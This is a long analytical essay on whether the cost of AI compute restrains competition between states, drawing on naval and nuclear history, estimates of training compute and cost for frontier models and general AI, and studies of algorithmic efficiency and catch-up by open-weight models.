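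The Washington Naval Treaty pushed naval competition from battleships into cruisers, but still left it less intense in the 1920s than it would otherwise have been. A cruiser cost much less than a battleship, and the five signatories built almost no battleships for more than a decade. The restraint ended when the politics changed, with Japan giving notice in 1934 that it would withdraw and the limits expiring at the end of 1936. A cap on the largest AI training runs could similarly save money and push the rivalry into whatever the cap left out, such as inference or algorithmic efficiency.

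### Nuclear weapons

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost the United States about $2 billion by the end of 1945 and employed about 130,000 people at its peak. More than four-fifths of the money went to plants that produced enriched uranium and plutonium, the fissile materials in the bombs. The Los Alamos laboratory, which designed the bombs, accounted for only about 4 per cent. As with frontier AI, much more of the entry cost went to a physical input and the plants that made it than to research and design.

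Few states have paid the cost of building nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. South Africa built six bombs and later dismantled them. Price explains only part of this, since Japan, West Germany and Sweden could all have afforded a bomb but decided against it. Their reasons included alliances, domestic opposition and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, in which most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons.

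The United States and the Soviet Union competed about as hard as any rivals in history. By its own government's count, the United States had 299 warheads in 1950, 18,638 in 1960 and 31,255 at its peak in 1967. The Soviet stockpile probably reached about 40,000 in the mid-1980s. The high cost of starting a nuclear program did not prevent this buildup, because additional warheads were fairly cheap once the plants existed. In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration relied on nuclear weapons partly to save money on soldiers and conventional arms. AI costs are somewhat similar, since training a model costs far more than running one more copy of it.

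When the superpowers agreed on limits, they again limited what they could count. A 1972 agreement froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could photograph. Both sides then fitted more warheads to each missile.

Nuclear plants also became targets. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and in 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Large, expensive facilities therefore attract coercion when their owners cannot hide them or replace them quickly, and some writers fear that data centres will too. But the two superpowers never fought each other directly, and nuclear weapons probably helped to prevent that war because of their destructiveness rather than their cost. Computing power would not have the same calming effect just because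 it is expensive.

Poor states that were determined enough still acquired nuclear weapons. In 1965 Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later Pakistan's prime minister, said that if India built a bomb, his people would eat grass to get one of their own. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch supplier to the uranium enrichment industry, brought home designs for enrichment centrifuges. Pakistan tested its first weapons in 1998, when its average income was around $500 a year. North Korea followed in 2006, about a decade after a famine, with some help from smuggling networks. Both countries took many years, so the barriers to building a bomb delayed them but did not stop them.

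Pakistan and North Korea could also stop well short of American or Russian numbers, because a few dozen warheads may be enough to deter a much stronger enemy. A weaker battleship fleet did not give a state the same protection. Germany's was the second largest in the world, but it spent most of the First World War in port because it was too weak to defeat the British. How many states a compute requirement excludes may depend on whether AI is more like nuclear weapons or battleships. If a fixed level of capability is enough for security, determined states can benefit even if they reach it late, but if only the lead matters, they must keep spending to stay close to the leader.

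### What famous races leave out

Historians have written much about the battleship race and the Cold War because both were so intense. Governments that gave up a weapon because of its price left much less of a record. Sweden's abandoned bomb programme, for example, gets far less attention than Pakistan's successful one. Famous cases therefore probably understate how often expense restrains states.

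These three cases show that expense is not always enough to calm a rivalry, but they don't show how much it usually helps. Alliances, ideology and two world wars also affected all three, and nobody can separate their effects from that of cost with so few examples. It is also unknown how the same rivals would have behaved if the weapons had been cheap. Britain and Germany might have built even more battleships, or lost interest in a ship that anyone could afford.

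### Chips and fissile material

The best-known comparison between compute and an earlier military technology is in Sastry and colleagues' appendix on uranium. To make weapons-grade uranium, a state mines ore, processes it into a powder called yellowcake, and enriches it in plants full of centrifuges. To make a frontier model, companies manufacture chips, install them in data centres, and use them to train the model. Both processes are slow, expensive and possible to monitor, and both have civilian and military uses. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that the parallel is loose in one respect. A chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because it is the machine that processes the data.

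In some ways, compute should be easier to control than nuclear technology. Governments that export nuclear technology coordinate their rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Each of the civilian goods with nuclear uses on its control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while some steps in chipmaking depend on a single company. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, finds the nuclear comparison appealing because frontier training is costly, physical and concentrated, but says it would become less persuasive if larger training runs stopped yielding better models, if algorithms improved greatly, or if developers could spread training across many sites.

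Chips are harder to trace than uranium, however, because they are not radioactive. Radioactivity helps officials detect uranium at borders and helps inspectors check what a plant has produced.

A more serious difference is that people can copy a finished model. A bomb design has seldom been enough for a state to build a bomb, because the state still had to produce the fissile material. Even with Khan's designs, Pakistan had to build and run thousands of centrifuges. A model's parameters, by contrast, already contain the result of training, which is the expensive stage. Stealing them is more like stealing enriched uranium that the thief can duplicate at will, although running the copies still takes some chips.

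Commercial demand also weakens the analogy. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to less than 5 per cent, while bombs typically use about 90 per cent, so a state that enriches far beyond what its reactors need reveals something about its intentions. AI chips reveal less, because the same chip can serve a hospital or an army. Commercial demand also changes who pays. Dreadnoughts had no paying customers, so the German parliament could slow the navy's growth by moving money to the army. A parliament that did the same today would barely affect data centres that companies build for paying customers.

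Physics sets a fairly firm lower limit on the amount of fissile material a bomb needs, whereas the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. For this reason, Sastry and colleagues expect progress in hardware and software to erode many controls on compute. Progress also makes old chips less valuable, while uranium enriched in the 1950s still works. In this respect chips are more like battleships. *Dreadnought* wiped out much of the value of Britain's existing fleet and gave Germany a chance to compete on more equal terms, if it could afford to build ships of the new type. A much better generation of chips could do the same for a state that is behind today, if the companies making them were willing and allowed to sell to it.

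## How much computing frontier and general AI requires

A state that wants its own frontier model must pay for the training run, the experiments before it, and enough chips to use the model afterwards. Outsiders can estimate these costs for existing models, but often only to within a factor of about five. For general AI, the estimates differ by many orders of magnitude.

### Estimating a training run from outside

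Developers of closed models rarely say how much compute they used, so analysts estimate it in one of two ways. They can multiply the number of chips by the length of the run, the chips' top speed and their utilisation, which is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. Or they can use the size of the model and the amount of training data. Training takes about six operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token, which is a word or a piece of one. Two are for making the prediction and four are for calculating how to adjust the parameter. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count. Notes by Glenn Lockwood describe a Microsoft model with 35 billion active parameters, built on a base that Microsoft trained on 30 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × 35 billion × 30 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the figure Belfield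 gives for GPT-4.

For closed models, the inputs to compute estimates are often guesses. Epoch AI estimates, partly from satellite images of a data centre in Arizona, that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At 40 per cent utilisation, those figures give a range of 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate for Sora Turbo, OpenAI's video generator, ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of 100.

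Developers occasionally correct outside estimates. Willison (2025) reports that Anthropic said Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40 per cent utilisation, $30 million pays for about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so an estimate of 10²⁶ would have been about five times too high.

Changes in training have made it harder to estimate how much compute a model took. According to Epoch AI, until 2024 most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining, in which they learn to predict text, as for all later training. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and learns from the successful ones. Outsiders seldom know how many attempts a model made. It is also harder to keep the chips busy during reinforcement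 learning. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that two Chinese companies used 15 to 35 per cent of their chips' capacity during pretraining and much less during reinforcement learning.

### Growth up to Grok 4, and the missing figures since

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all. As of July 2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's xAI released in July 2025. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4, which was released 28 months earlier. The compute used in the largest known run therefore grew about fourfold a year between the two releases.

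Training compute has not grown with every new model. OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because it got more from extra reinforcement learning than from a larger pretraining run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause in the growth of pretraining runs to this less compute-intensive method and to a shortage of chips.

Most closed models from 2026 have no published estimate of their training compute. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* noted that data on closed frontier models was limited after early 2025. Observers suspected that Anthropic had greatly enlarged the pretraining run for Claude Mythos Preview, but *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports this only as speculation.

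OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas, in its largest run so far, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* identifies the chips as Nvidia's Grace Blackwell generation, which is roughly 2.5 times as fast as the H100. If 100,000 of them ran for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, they performed about 9 × 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI has not published the duration, however, and a 60-day run would give 5 × 10²⁶ operations, while a 200-day run would give 1.7 × 10²⁷. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have meant about 3 × 10²⁷ by September 2026, so either the trend has slowed or the run was larger than these assumptions suggest.

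OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) gives a different measure, which scores how well the company's models predict the next token in a fixed set of data. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and recent models below 0.8. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the score has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Better methods lower the score as well as more compute, so the faster fall doesn't by itself show a huge increase in compute. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI credits long-term investment in both research and compute, without saying how much each contributed.

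### A run the size of Grok 4's

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 145,000 H100 chips running for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation, since each chip performs about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in that time. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimate that xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and needed 300 megawatts. At the same $35,000 and 1.5 kilowatts per chip, 145,000 chips would cost about $5.1 billion and draw about 220 megawatts, about as much as 180,000 households use.

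Other sources give somewhat higher figures. For Grok 4, Epoch AI starts from the H100's maximum of 700 watts, doubles it for switches and other equipment, and adds a fifth for cooling and power conversion, so the 145,000 chips would need almost 250 megawatts at full load. An Amazon data centre in Indiana that Anthropic uses has a capital cost of about $50,000 per H100-equivalent. At that rate, a data centre with 145,000 H100s would cost $7.3 billion.

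A state could also buy fewer chips and wait longer.

| H100s | Days for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Hardware cost | Power | Growth of leading runs in that time, at fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 50 | $10 billion | 435 MW | 1.2-fold |
| 145,000 | 100 | $5.1 billion | 220 MW | 1.6-fold |
| 72,000 | 200 | $2.5 billion | 110 MW | 2.4-fold |
| 25,000 | 580 | $0.9 billion | 38 MW | 13-fold |

The hardware for a training run on 25,000 chips costs less than $1 billion, but by the time the model is finished, the leaders' runs may be 13 times as large. This approach could suit a state that only needs a particular capability, but not one that must stay close to the leader. The biggest data centre Epoch AI knows of has as much computing capacity as 1.5 million H100s and could in principle complete the same run in ten days.

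### The run, the experiments and the cluster

In the example, 145,000 chips running for 100 days use 348 million H100-hours, which cost about $700 million at $2 an hour. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 itself took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in that many hours, the chips would need a utilisation of about 57 per cent, rather than the 40 per cent in the example. Perhaps xAI kept its chips unusually busy, or did some of the work at a lower numerical precision, at which they run faster. Epoch AI's estimates of the hours and the FLOP both rest largely on xAI's vague public statements, so one of them may be wrong.

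The final run is a small part of what a developer spends on computing. Before it, researchers test ideas on small models, generate training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and that the final runs of released models accounted for 9.6 per cent of it. Two much smaller Chinese companies published their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of $141 million at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent of $216 million at Z.ai. At these shares, a programme built around a single $700 million run would spend $3 billion to $7 billion on compute.

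These percentages are rough. The OpenAI total comes from investor documents that included a forecast for the last quarter of the year. MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. Still, it would be surprising if all three companies spent most of their research compute on final runs.

A latecomer may be able to skip many experiments because it can see which ideas worked for the leaders. It would then spend a larger share of its budget on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to show whether it holds. If it does, a state content to follow would pay much less to enter than the leader did.

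Buying the cluster costs around ten times as much as the training run by Belfield's estimate, and about seven times as much in the example. The difference is large because chips last for years, so a 100-day run uses up only a fraction of their value. The owner can use them for other work afterwards, but has to raise the $5 billion first. A state can avoid this by renting, but it then depends on a provider, usually a foreign one, whose government may refuse access.

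### How fast the cost has risen

In 2024 Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated that the cost of frontier training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Their estimate includes energy and hardware depreciation for the final training run, but not the cost of earlier experiments.

Later figures fall on both sides of that rate. Epoch AI now gives growth of 3.5-fold a year, which is about what its other trends imply: compute has grown fivefold a year and chip performance per dollar by 49 per cent. Dror Poleg's chart in *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, shows that the cost of the most expensive run has risen only about tenfold since GPT-4. If that run was Grok 4's, the increase took 28 months, or about 2.7-fold a year. Cottier's estimate has thus held up fairly well for the models with known costs. The missing 2026 models could raise the rate but could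 hardly lower it, because the chart tracks the highest cost so far.

The difference between the rates matters to a government planning ahead. If a training run costs $490 million at the start, three years of growth raises the cost to $6.8 billion at 2.4-fold a year and $21 billion at 3.5-fold. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, conclude that nearly all states cannot feasibly train models at the leaders' pace, although many could run models on their own chips. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* counts only five companies that have been able to spend the billions of dollars now needed to develop a leading model, and judges that three of them have little to show for it.

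Electricity demand is rising as well. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* finds that the power needed to train frontier models was doubling every year as of 2025, even though chips were becoming about 40 per cent more efficient annually. Pilz and colleagues calculate that, if current trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. They regard power as the main obstacle.

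Their projection also casts doubt on whether training compute can keep growing fivefold a year. The supercomputer projected for 2030 could perform about 7 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation. If training compute grew fivefold a year from Grok 4, a run in mid-2030 would need more than ten times as many. Training compute has grown faster than individual supercomputers partly because developers have run training for longer, which they cannot do indefinitely. To keep up the pace, they would have to link several sites or build larger ones than the trend suggests.

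### Running the finished model

After training, a state still needs chips to run each AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a long task in many steps.

The model must first fit into the chips' memory. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. This group of chips can serve many agents at once, but each agent needs more memory for what it has read and done, and a share of the chips' time.

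Producing one token takes about two operations per active parameter. If a model has 100 billion active parameters and each agent produces 50 tokens a second, each agent needs 10¹³ operations a second. If an H100 achieves 10 per cent of its top speed on this work, it can support ten agents, so 1,000 chips could run 10,000 agents and the 145,000 chips in the training example could run 1.45 million. Other assumptions would change these totals, but a state with 145 times as many chips of the same type could still run about 145 times as many agents on the same model.

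The number of AI agents a state can run depends heavily on the type of chip it has. Epoch AI's index of capacity for running agents counts how many requests a chip can serve at once when each agent already has 262,000 tokens in memory. On that index, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of the older H200, as the Russian technology site iXBT reported in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Its advantage in arithmetic speed is much smaller. The factor of eight is uncertain, because in a test with Kimi K3 the GB300 delivered only about half of what the index predicted. But if it is roughly right, a comparison in H100-equivalents understates how many more agents a state with the newest chips can run.

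A small stock of computing power is enough for some purposes. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that a full attempt by a model to break into a simulated company network cost about £65. Ten thousand attempts would cost £650,000, which almost any government could afford. A large stock matters more when a state wants millions of AI agents working at once, for example to search all of a rival's software for flaws or to speed up its own weapons research.

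OpenAI spent $5 billion on research and training in 2024 and about $1.8 billion on inference (running its models), although the inference figure probably leaves out what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products. A government with no paying customers could divide its chips differently. In a crisis, it might move most of them from training to running agents, which would delay its next model.

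### Estimates for general AI

Ajeya Cotra's draft report *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) is the best-known attempt to estimate the compute needed for something like general AI. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra based her estimates on biological computation. If a human brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, a figure that could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, it has performed about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 32. All the nervous systems that have ever existed might have performed about 10⁴¹ operations in total.

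Cotra gave most weight to cases between these extremes, in which developers train a network comparable in size to the brain. The estimate then depends heavily on how long the model has to act before it learns whether it acted well. If that takes a month instead of a second, training takes 2.6 million times as much compute. Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050, which she revised to about 2040 in 2022. Tom Davidson extended her approach in 2023, using a best guess of 10³⁶ FLOP for general AI, assuming the algorithms of 2020.

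In February 2026 the blog Astral Codex Ten compared several of Cotra's and Davidson's inputs, such as yearly growth in spending on AI, with more recent estimates. Growth rates can show how quickly developers are approaching a given amount of compute, but not how much compute general AI needs. Cotra's lowest anchor, the compute of a human lifetime, looks too low for current methods, since training Grok 4 used about 500 times that much and hardly anyone considered it general AI.

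Recent figures are much lower than Davidson's. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters in September 2026 that he personally believed the company had reached general AI and that Astra might be the model that did it. If so, about 10²⁷ FLOP was enough, but he was introducing a product, and others dispute the claim. In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, a leading company has enough data centres for runs of 10²⁸ FLOP shortly before AI takes over most AI research. Pruet and colleagues' illustrative run, 2,500 times larger than any so far, would be about 10³⁰ FLOP if Grok 4's was the largest. None of these figures comes from a theory of what intelligence requires, and the last two only illustrate a possible future.

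People also mean different things by general AI. A system that writes software as well as an expert probably needs less compute than one that can run a company for a year. Algorithmic efficiency accounts for more of the spread in estimates, because an estimate based on 2020 methods becomes too high as methods improve. A model that reasons for longer when it is used may also need less training compute.

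Better data on training runs would not remove the uncertainty about how much compute general AI requires. Developers can predict fairly well how much additional compute will lower a model's prediction error, but not which abilities the model will gain. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects new capabilities when the score on OpenAI's test reaches 0.68 to 0.7, but says OpenAI does not know what they will be.

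The next table converts possible requirements into the hardware of the earlier example, with H100s running for 100 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s | Hardware cost | Power | When fivefold growth from Grok 4 would reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 290,000 | $10 billion | 0.4 GW | end of 2025 |
| 10²⁸ | 2.9 million | $100 billion | 4 GW | mid-2027 |
| 10²⁹ | 29 million | $1 trillion | 43 GW | late 2028 |
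| 10³⁰ | 290 million | $10 trillion | 430 GW | early 2030 |
| 10³¹ | 2.9 billion | $100 trillion | 4,300 GW | late 2031 |

Newer chips considerably reduce the cost and power needed. Belfield, for instance, expects a run of 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 to need 5 gigawatts and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. The dates for the larger runs are also optimistic because of the limits on individual clusters.

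### What a low or a high requirement would mean for states

If 10²⁷ FLOP is enough to train general AI, a medium-sized rich country could afford the $10 billion cluster required, so the number of states competing would depend mostly on who can buy the chips. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, competitors usually act more hastily when there are more of them. Governments would also have little warning, because a data centre that could train general AI would look like many already in operation. Once several states had general AI, the number of agents each could run would matter more, so large stocks of chips would still be an advantage.

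If advanced AI required 10²⁹ FLOP, only the United States and perhaps China could pay for it alone, and other states would have to join a larger project. Belfield suggests a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. He compares the cost to that of developing the F-35 fighter, which he puts at roughly $400 billion and which the United States also shared with allies. Pooling costs in this way would leave two or three competing blocs, each with a strong reason to watch and obstruct the others.

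If the requirement is 10³¹ or more, nobody can meet it with current technology, and continued growth in spending would not help for long. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded faster than the industry partly because they used only 15 to 20 per cent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. As that share rises, their growth will depend more on how many chips the world makes. For the two companies to keep quadrupling their compute every year, the industry would then have to more than double its investment each year, starting from about $1 trillion. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI itself greatly speeds up economic growth. Companies might ask governments to contribute, and the expense would begin to restrain states as it does in Richardson's model. Rivals would also have years to notice the project and either negotiate or prepare to attack it.

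Governments have to decide how much to spend before they know how much compute general AI requires. If officials think 10²⁸ FLOP might be enough, they have reason to treat a rival's next large cluster as urgent, even if the true requirement is a thousand times higher. They would worry less if a series of large training runs fell short of general AI, but by then both sides would have already paid for the clusters.

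## How fast a given capability becomes cheaper to match

The first developer to reach a new capability usually pays the most for it, because chips and algorithmic efficiency improve over time. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown report that training a program to classify photographs with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8-fold a year. If frontier AI gets cheaper at a similar rate, the cost of compute keeps a state from matching a given capability for only a few years. But estimates of the rate for language models range from about threefold to sixtyfold a year.

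### Three estimates of the rate

Analysts measure algorithmic efficiency by the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. A method that halves this compute doubles efficiency. Most studies count better training data as part of the gain, because they cannot separate it from better algorithms.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted the next word in two standard collections of text. The study fitted an equation in which a model's error falls as its size and training data grow, and each passing year acts like a further increase in both. The compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, so it fell nearly threefold a year, with an uncertainty range of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. The study covers only pretraining, so it misses gains from later stages of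 training.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used tests of ability instead of text prediction. Most such tests soon become too easy to distinguish new models, so they combined results from 38 tests and 179 models into a single scale of capability, C. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k is how strongly capability responds to compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. Among leading models b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The weak point is k, which comes from just three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The three families taken separately give annual gains of about 4, 5 and 20, and the uncertainty within each widens the range to between 1 and 50.

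The highest estimate comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach each of a dozen capability levels between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year. An average that gave more weight to the levels with better data was about 60-fold. The author's best guess was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lay between 2 and 200.

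### Why the estimates differ

The two studies by Ho and colleagues mostly measure how fast methods improve at the frontier, while MIRI measures how fast others catch up with an existing result. Unlike pioneers, followers know the goal is reachable and can use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97 per cent of its teacher's ability with 3 per cent of the training compute. The 2025 study by Ho and colleagues excludes distilled models from its main estimate, while MIRI includes them. Catch-up is the more relevant measure for a state that wants to follow a leader, provided the state can get hold of the stronger model's outputs.

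Some pairs of models show very fast catch-up. According to the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a small model in the Qwen3 series from the Chinese company Alibaba outperformed a much larger Qwen2.5 model released seven and a half months earlier, with a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to a roughly 40-fold reduction in training compute per year. But the small model reasons at length before answering, so running it uses up some of the compute saved in training. Newer models are also more likely to have been trained for the tests, which makes them look more capable than they are.

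The 60-fold average depends heavily on a few unusual models. xAI's Grok 3 used an exceptionally large amount of compute to become the first model to reach one capability level, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched it with roughly a tenth as much. A week is too short for better methods to explain that difference. Excluding Grok 3 and one large Llama model lowers the average from 57 to 44 but leaves the median at 16, so the median is the safer figure.

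*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that three sources agree on a rate of three to four times a year. However, one of the three measures the price of running models and another is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50, and says that this guess might change from one day to the next.

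A more basic objection is that efficiency gains depend on the size of the training run. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without various improvements made since 2012. Together, the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Most of the historical gain appears to come from the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Its advantage over the older design grew from 8-fold to 29-fold as the target performance rose. Gundlach and colleagues calculate a total gain of about 3,360-fold for a typical large run of 2023, but perhaps only 20-fold for a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP.

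If Gundlach and colleagues are right, new methods help developers with large clusters most. Part of the measured annual gain also came from using the transformer at larger scale, which does not help a state trying to match a model that is already a transformer. But they extrapolated from tiny experiments to training runs at least 100,000 times larger. This objection applies less to MIRI's method, which counts only models trained with less compute that developers actually built.

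### A state with a fiftieth of the chips

A state with 1/R as many chips as the leader needs ln R / ln g years to match the leader's present capability, where g is the factor by which efficiency improves each year. The next table gives this time for a state with one fiftieth of the leader's chips. The third column assumes the state spends the same amount each year on newer chips, and that computing power per dollar rises 49 per cent a year, as Epoch AI estimates. The last column shows how much the largest training runs would grow over the period in the second column if they kept growing fivefold a year.

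| Annual gain in efficiency | Years to match, same chips | Years to match, same budget | Growth of the largest runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.6 | 2.6 | 310-fold |
| 6-fold | 2.2 | 1.8 | 34-fold |
| 16-fold | 1.4 | 1.2 | 10-fold |
| 60-fold | 1.0 | 0.9 | 5-fold |

These periods apply only if the state learns of new methods as soon as the leader does, which has become less likely. Pilz, Heim and Brown note that in 2019 OpenAI described in detail how it designed and trained GPT-2, but in 2023 it published almost nothing about how it designed and trained GPT-4. The state also needs people who can run a large training project. But it could save years by copying a finished model.

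### Wider access and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of rising efficiency. The access effect is that a given capability costs less, so more actors can reach it. The performance effect is that the same money buys a more capable model, which benefits the leader too.

Suppose three actors keep the chips they have, and efficiency rises sixfold a year. The second has a fiftieth of the first's compute, and the third has a fiftieth of the second's. When the first reaches a new capability, the second matches it 2.2 years later, and the third matches it 4.4 years after the first. By then the first can train a model that would have required 2,500 times its compute when it reached that capability, so all three have improved but remain in the same order.

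In this simple case the leader keeps its advantage without extending it. The gap widens if the leader increases its spending faster than others or keeps its best methods secret. Pilz, Heim and Brown expect both, at least for a time. They cite estimates that AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly among the largest spenders.

A large difference in compute can look small when it is expressed in time. On the capability scale from Ho and colleagues (2025), with k at 0.168, a fifty-fold shortage of compute lowers capability by 0.66 units. The frontier advances by about 0.55 units a year, so as a rough estimate, a state that always had one fiftieth of the leader's compute, and equally good methods, would stay about 14 months behind. Estimates from the three Llama families range from 10 to 17 months, a much narrower range than their estimates of efficiency itself.

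But the state would have to increase its compute as fast as the leader did. If it stopped buying chips, better methods alone would raise its capability by about 0.3 units a year, and it would fall further behind. After four years it would be about three years behind the leader, even though it would have passed today's best models in the third year.

The leader's advantage shrinks when extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger cluster no longer helps much, and anyone can catch up. The same may be true of some military tasks. For instance, software that recognises a fixed set of spoken commands gains little from getting better at recognising rare words. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out that even then, an actor with more chips can run more copies of the same model, or run them faster.

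### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models can help test these predictions because they are available to states that cannot train a frontier model. In 2025, the International AI Safety Report put their lag at less than a year. On the scale used above, that corresponds to having at most about 26 times less compute, if methods are equally good. But the lag alone is weak evidence about efficiency, since the developers of open-weight models may have had more compute than that, or may have relied on distillation.

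The best recent evidence on cyber attacks is a joint test by the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, which Woodward and Rogoyski describe. In July 2026 the two institutes compared Kimi K3, the Chinese open-weight model, with leading closed models. One task was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
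|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete break-ins, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |
| Browser flaws turned into full control, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |

Woodward and Rogoyski give the results as scores, and converting them into a lag in months requires some guesswork. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models completed more than half of a simulated attack on a company. Kimi K3 reached about the halfway point in July. If the two simulations were equally hard, Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the best public models. The lag for the browser flaws can't be estimated until an open-weight model succeeds with some of them.

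The two institutes turned off the closed models' safeguards for the test, so the gap is larger than an ordinary customer would notice. This is probably the right comparison for competition between states, since a government might obtain an unrestricted version from a company in its territory.

The results fit both effects that Pilz, Heim and Brown describe. A state with a few dozen chips can now run a model that sometimes breaks into a weakly defended network without human help, which only closed models could do before. But the best closed models had already advanced to attacks that Kimi K3 could not complete at all. A state that relies on open-weight models gets this capability much sooner than the table above suggests, because it does not have to train anything. However, it depends on foreign companies continuing to publish their models.

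### Whether the barrier disappears

Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that training large models no longer gives anyone a lasting advantage. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, which matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in January 2025 at a reported training cost of less than $6 million. Amodei had predicted in 2024 that frontier training runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. Grogan says the difference refutes the idea that high costs protect the leaders. He also cites GPT-5, which improved on GPT-4.5 with less pretraining.

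The comparison with Amodei's forecast is misleading because DeepSeek matched an existing model, while Amodei was predicting the cost of building future models. The reported $6 million also excludes the cost of earlier experiments and of buying the chips. Astra showed that GPT-5 did not mark the end of large training runs. Grogan's evidence supports the access effect well, but it does not show that the performance effect has disappeared.

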